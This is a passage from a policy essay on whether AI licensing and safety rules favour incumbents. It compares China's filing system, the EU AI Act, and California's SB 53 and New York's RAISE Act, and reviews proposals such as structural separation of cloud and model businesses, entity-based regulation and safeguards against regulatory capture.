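The clearest beneficiaries are Chinese developers as a group. The 2024 standard required a service built on another company's model to use one that Chinese officials had already cleared, which ruled out ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Apple therefore turned to Alibaba for AI features on iPhones sold in China, and was still waiting for approval in mid-2025. The rule may have taken little business from American AI companies, since most did not offer their services in mainland China. But it fits Stigler's theory better than it fits the investors'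 version, because it protects a national industry, including its start-ups, from foreign competitors.

China's rules also require a much simpler kind of testing than Altman or Marcus had in mind. A few people can check 2,000 answers for political content in a week or two. Testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon takes specialists and secure laboratories, which a small developer would find much harder to pay for.

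### The European Union's AI Act

The EU does not require permission to train or release a general-purpose model. Since August 2025, developers have had to keep technical documents, give information to companies that build on their models, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Open-weight developers are exempt from the first two duties unless their models pose a "systemic risk".

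The law presumes such a risk above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American reporting threshold. A training run of this size costs about $22 million, by the same method that gave $225 million for 10^26 operations, and a well-funded start-up can afford that. The model's developer must notify the European Commission, test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The reporting duty is not fully clear because, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the Act defines a serious incident only for AI systems, the finished products, and not for the models inside them. That uncertainty is harder on small developers, which have fewer lawyers.

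On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is 3 per cent for companies with revenue above €500 million, but a far larger share of revenue for small ones. A start-up with revenue of €20 million could be fined up to €15 million, or 75 per cent of its revenue, although the Commission must keep penalties proportionate and so would be unlikely to impose that much.

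Companies have delayed products in Europe, but mostly for reasons other than the AI Act. Google launched its Bard chatbot there in July 2023, months after Britain and the United States, because of questions from Ireland's privacy regulator. Meta held back its AI assistant until March 2025 after a dispute about training on users' posts. Apple postponed its AI features and blamed the EU's competition rules. All these delays began before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied, and all affected very large companies. The delays left some room for European competitors, but few could use it.

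Mistral, a Paris start-up founded in April 2023, is the main European entrant. It raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, a month after the duties took effect, with most of the money coming from the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML. Investors evidently did not think the Act would ruin the company, although Mistral has always had far less computing power than the leading American companies. The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months, which is too short a time to draw any conclusion about entry or withdrawal.

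### Chips, capital and state support

Other differences between the three markets are large enough to hide the effect of regulation. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on chips. Even so, DeepSeek had an unusual advantage, because its parent hedge fund had bought about 10,000 Nvidia chips before the restrictions. If few Chinese companies are at the frontier, the cause could easily be American export restrictions rather than China's filing system.

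The gap in private investment is even wider. Private investors put about $109 billion into American AI companies in 2024 and $9 billion into Chinese ones, according to Stanford University's AI Index, and the leading European countries received even less. Europe had few developers of large models before the AI Act, so their scarcity now is weak evidence of the law's effect.

State support may have covered Chinese start-ups' filing costs many times over. Chinese cities have subsidised computing for start-ups and invested in them directly. In March 2025, for instance, funds backed by Hangzhou's government helped put more than 1 billion yuan (about $140 million) into Zhipu, now called Z.ai. A similar licence without subsidies might have kept out more companies.

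Some Chinese start-ups have since stopped competing to build the most advanced models. In early 2025, 01.AI stopped training very large models and Baichuan turned to medical AI, although both had completed the filing process. They faced high computing costs and a price war in which DeepSeek, ByteDance and Alibaba had cut some prices by more than 90 per cent.

A comparison within China would avoid some of these problems, since companies that make chatbots for the public have to file and companies that make AI only for use inside factories generally don't. Both face the same chip restrictions and can apply for many of the same subsidies. If far fewer start-ups had entered the chatbot market after August 2023, relative to industrial AI, that would be better evidence that the filing requirement is a barrier than DeepSeek's success is that it isn't.

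## Can AI rules be written so that incumbents gain less?

Lawmakers can write AI rules that cost small developers very little, and California and New York have already done so. Both states put the heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and neither requires government approval before a model is released. It is harder to stop large companies from weakening such rules, or to address advantages that don't come from regulation, such as owning the data centres their competitors rent. Several groups of scholars have proposed remedies for these problems, and the record in telecom, banking and health care suggests some would work better than others.

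### What California and New York require

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), has been in force since January 2026. It applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. When these developers release a model, they must publish a short report on its intended uses and any restrictions. They must also tell the state within 15 days about any critical safety incident, such as an injury caused by losing control of a model.

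Developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how they test for catastrophic risks, meaning the risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. They must publish summaries of these tests when they release a model, and report to the state, usually every three months, on the risks of models they use internally.

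New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter bill. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to changes, which became law in March 2026. The amended text, in New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies most of California's wording but adds a few duties.

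| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | Licence, as Altman described it |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Never enacted |
| Before release | Publish a report, on the day of release at the latest | The same; large developers must also have filed a statement and paid a fee | Pass tests and get permission |
| Can the government refuse? | No | No | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | Not specified |
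| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Loss of the licence |

New York's filing rule comes closest to a licence. A large developer may not develop or run a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a statement naming its main owners and contacts, and it must renew that statement every two years. But the Act gives officials no grounds for refusing a complete statement, so the rule is a registration requirement rather than a licence.

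### Who escapes the heavier duties

The revenue test solves a problem with compute thresholds, which cover more and more small developers as computing gets cheaper. If a company with ten employees can afford a run of 10^26 operations in 2035, it will still face only the lighter duties in California. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that New York originally defined large developers by computing power and switched to revenue in the amendments. The test also exempts some rich newcomers from the heavier duties, such as a start-up that has raised $3 billion but has no revenue.

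An exemption can discourage a company from growing past the threshold, but here the effect is probably small. If the extra duties cost $5 million a year, a company just above the threshold would spend 1 per cent of its revenue on them. It would not have to wait for anyone's decision, and delay would probably harm a start-up more than paperwork would.

The cost is low partly because the laws require little. Each developer writes its own framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A law that enforces a company's own promises gives it a reason to promise less. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by ARI, a group that campaigns for stricter rules, points out that no American law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. It adds that all three leading developers have retreated from their own commitments, or worked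 around them, in the past two years. The penalties are also tiny for these companies. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent an average of $1 million every seven and a half minutes.

New York's experience shows how companies can capture a law of this kind. Andrews reported in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the legislature passed a stricter bill, but the text Hochul approved cut back developers' duties after pressure from the technology industry. Hochul had first proposed a complete rewrite, which legislative leaders strengthened, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The final Act has no outside audits or whistleblower protections, and its fines are lower than in the original bill, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. This is corrosive capture, which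 weakens a rule for everyone, and it gave large companies no new protection from small ones.

The thresholds are another target. Congress loosened the threshold for strict bank rules in 2018, and Silicon Valley Bank was below the new line when it failed. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions in SB 53, after hearing from industry, academics and open-source developers. Large companies can afford to attend every year. Congress could also override the state laws, and OpenAI has already offered it a draft. Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the company published its blueprint for a federal framework in the same week in June that Altman met congressional leaders.

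### Critics of licensing who want other rules

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, opposed licensing within a month of Altman's testimony. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they argued that criminals would train models without a licence. A government could monitor data centres for large training runs, but it would have to watch ever smaller ones as costs fell. For example, training an image classifier to a fixed standard took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012.

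Their other example was Falcon, then one of the best open-weight language models. It was trained on 384 chips for 60 days, at a cost they estimated at under $1 million. At the hourly prices they quote, it would cost $0.8 million to $2.3 million, though bulk buyers usually pay less.

Kapoor and Narayanan thought a licence would provide a few years' delay at most, while making thousands of apps depend on the same few models and share their security flaws. If most employers used the same model to screen job applications, someone it rejected once might be rejected everywhere. They also considered the lobbying for licences a form of regulatory capture.

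They were right that any given ability becomes cheaper to reproduce. But training at the frontier has become more expensive, so a licence for the frontier would still cover only a few companies. A few years to prepare might also be useful. China's filing system shows that a government can enforce a permission rule on companies that serve the public, even if it can't find every secret training run.

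Kapoor and Narayanan proposed that academics, companies and non-profits build and test advanced models in the open. Sixteen days later they called for mandatory transparency reports, according to the *ai policy* archive of their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. SB 53 now requires something similar from frontier developers.

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, were more sceptical of the alternatives. They examined whether the government had the technical means and staff to carry out disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. The article circulated in 2023, and its main points appear in Stanford HAI's brief *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023). The brief warns that any of the four, not only licensing, may concentrate the market. The EU's privacy law supports this, since it required no licence and small vendors still lost customers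 in its first weeks. The brief also points out that there is no agreed way to measure properties such as "dangerous capabilities", and that a new AI agency could duplicate or contradict the work of agencies that already regulate AI in their own fields.

Guha and colleagues preferred incident reports and outside audits overseen by the government. Both would let officials learn about the technology and check companies' claims without hiring a huge staff. But there is reason to doubt audits, since the health-records software company eClinicalWorks allegedly tailored its product to its certifier's test.

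Auditors may also have a reason to be lenient. Before 2008, banks that sold mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later collapsed. If an AI developer could choose its own auditor, it could choose the most lenient one. A regulator could prevent this by assigning auditors and charging developers according to their size, so that a small company would pay less than Google.

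### Keeping the owner of the data centres out of the model business

Gurley and Andreessen concluded from history that the government should stay away from AI, but two law professors who study regulated industries concluded that it should intervene early, before the leading companies have the political power to stop it. *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Sitaraman and Narechania, 2023) presented a short version of their argument weeks after Gurley's talk, and *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) presents the full version.

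The AI industry can be divided into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. Nvidia designs most of the chips, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft run most of the cloud. A start-up that trains its model on Google's computers is therefore buying from a competitor. Google could charge the start-up more, make it wait longer when chips are scarce, or copy its product.

The same problem limits how much open-weight models can help competition. Gurley saw them as the main threat to the incumbents, but a free model still has to run on somebody's computers. Narechania and Sitaraman give the example of MongoDB, an open-source database. In 2019 Amazon released a competing service based on MongoDB, which it ran on its own cloud.

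Narechania and Sitaraman's main remedy is structural separation, under which a company that runs a cloud business could not also sell AI models or applications. The precedent is the Hepburn Act of 1906, which tried to stop railroads from carrying goods in which they had a stake, because a railroad that owned a coal mine had an incentive to mistreat other mines. A milder remedy is equal access. Google, for example, could keep both its cloud and AI businesses, but would have to serve its competitors on the same published terms as its own AI teams. Narechania and Sitaraman consider separation easier to enforce, because an official only has to check whether a company owns the forbidden business, rather than examine prices, waiting times and quality for every customer. But they see a use for both remedies, since a separated cloud company could still overcharge.

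Telecom history mostly supports separating network owners from the businesses that depend on their networks. Competitors took much of the long-distance market after the 1984 break-up separated AT&T from the local networks. The 1996 Act instead required the local Bell companies to give competitors access to their networks, and the Bells resisted for years. Competition law was little help. In 2009 the Supreme Court rejected a complaint from internet providers that AT&T charged them high wholesale prices while selling its own service cheaply.

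Separation rules can also weaken over time. The Hepburn Act exempted timber, and in 1909 the Supreme Court read it so narrowly that a railroad could still carry coal from a company whose shares it owned. In 1999, after decades of keeping banks and securities firms apart, Congress let them combine. An AI law would face the same pressure for exceptions, and cloud companies would have plausible technical arguments for them. Narechania and Sitaraman themselves accept that chips and cloud computing may work better under one owner.

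The main drawback of banning large technology companies from buying stakes in AI developers would probably be lost investment. Amazon and Google have put billions of dollars into Anthropic, as Microsoft has into OpenAI. If the law had banned such stakes in 2023, Anthropic might not have had the money to overtake OpenAI among business customers. Public computing could replace some of that support. California's SB 53 calls for a plan for a state-owned cluster called CalCompute, but only if the legislature funds the work.

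Unlike a safety rule, separation costs a start-up almost nothing, because a start-up has no cloud business to sell. But separation would not stop a model from helping someone make a virus, so it could supplement a safety rule but not replace one.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposed a safety rule that applies to large developers as companies. Its sample law would cover anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on research towards general-purpose AI. Dean Ball later joined the White House's science office.

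Rules that apply to a model once its training passes a compute threshold drew several objections. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in 2024, was better at maths and coding than many larger ones, yet its training almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations. Lawyers would also have to decide what to count when a training run fails halfway and starts again, or when one model generates the data for another. Companies would have a reason to choose whichever answer kept them under the threshold. A rule that applied only to models with dangerous abilities would be worse, because a developer could avoid it by not looking for those abilities.

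Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks. A bank can make a safe product risky overnight by managing itself badly, whereas a pill seldom becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. An AI company might let a spy steal its methods or use a flawed model to monitor its own security, and no test of a single product would reveal either problem. Under their approach, the company would regularly report any dangerous abilities it had found. Nobody would have to decide whether an updated model counted as a new one, which is a serious difficulty for FDA-style approval.

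A spending threshold of $1 billion would spare most newcomers. It is several times what MiniMax or Z.ai spent on research computing in a year, but far below OpenAI's budget. Unlike California's revenue test, it could also cover a well-funded start-up with no sales.

Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave open what the covered companies would have to do. Their examples range from publishing information to the constant inspection and operating licences required of nuclear power plants. If lawmakers chose the strictest requirements, a company that reached the $1 billion threshold would face a high barrier just as it began to threaten the leaders.

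A developer might try to avoid the rule by splitting its research among several companies. Bank regulators already treat companies under common control as one. With only five to ten American firms at the frontier, this would also be easy to spot. The bigger weakness is that dangerous abilities may spread to developers far below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they don't have a very good answer to this.

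The largest banks have not clearly gained market share under rules that become stricter with size, which offers some reassurance about competition. But banking also suggests two risks of this approach. Supervisors who spend years inside the same five companies may come to share their view of what is reasonable. Customers might also treat government supervision as an endorsement, much as creditors lent at low interest rates to banks they expected the government to rescue.

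### Protecting the regulator

All these proposals depend on officials who can resist the companies they oversee. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act has an expiry date or limits officials' later jobs in the AI industry, although general state ethics laws cover some of those jobs.

Federal law makes senior bank examiners wait a year before joining a bank they supervised. Congress passed the rule after an examiner went to work for Riggs Bank. It is narrow, because examiners can still join a competing bank. A broader ban would make recruiting harder in AI than in banking, because a handful of companies offer many of the best AI jobs. If engineers had to give up all of those jobs for two years after leaving the agency, few would join unless it paid them while they waited. A company that wanted a weak regulator might even support a very strict ban, because the agency would then have nobody who understood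 the models.

**Open records.** Gurley wanted the government to publish every donation immediately. A law could also require disclosure of meetings. The Federal Communications Commission already makes people who lobby it on most pending rules file a public summary. The burden is small, though a start-up might have to reveal some of its plans. The benefit may also be small. Verizon's lobbying in Pennsylvania was public knowledge, and the law it wanted is still in force. Companies can also shift their spending to areas the records don't cover, such as university research, which the policy experts in Wei and colleagues' study mentioned more often than donations. Both state laws keep individual incident reports secret, which protects security and trade secrets but makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether officials treat one company more gently than another.

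An agency with its own technical staff can test models itself instead of relying on what developers tell it. Fifty engineers at $500,000 each would cost $25 million a year, which is a lot for a state office but only $5 million each if five developers shared the bill. New York will charge large developers for its office's costs. Industry funding has a bad precedent in banking. The Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by fees from the lenders it supervised, and some lenders could choose their regulator. The mortgage lender Countrywide switched to it in 2007, and Congress abolished the agency after the financial crisis. New York's developers can't switch to a different office, which removes most of the incentive to attract or keep fee payers through lenient supervision.

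**Expiry dates.** Supporters of a law that expires have to defend it again. In 1978 Congress set a date for closing the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had protected the airlines for 40 years, and the board closed at the start of 1985. An expiry date would also have helped in Pennsylvania, where bills to loosen the limits on public networks died in committee. Verizon and its allies would have had to win a vote to renew the limits, rather than just block a vote on loosening them.

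But every renewal is also a chance to lobby. The law that lets the FDA collect fees from drug makers expires every five years, and the agency negotiates the terms of the next one with the industry. An AI safety law with a five-year limit could lapse because Congress was busy, or be renewed without its strongest duties. Congress could reduce that risk by keeping the reporting duties in force and letting only the power to block a release expire, which start-ups have most reason to fear.
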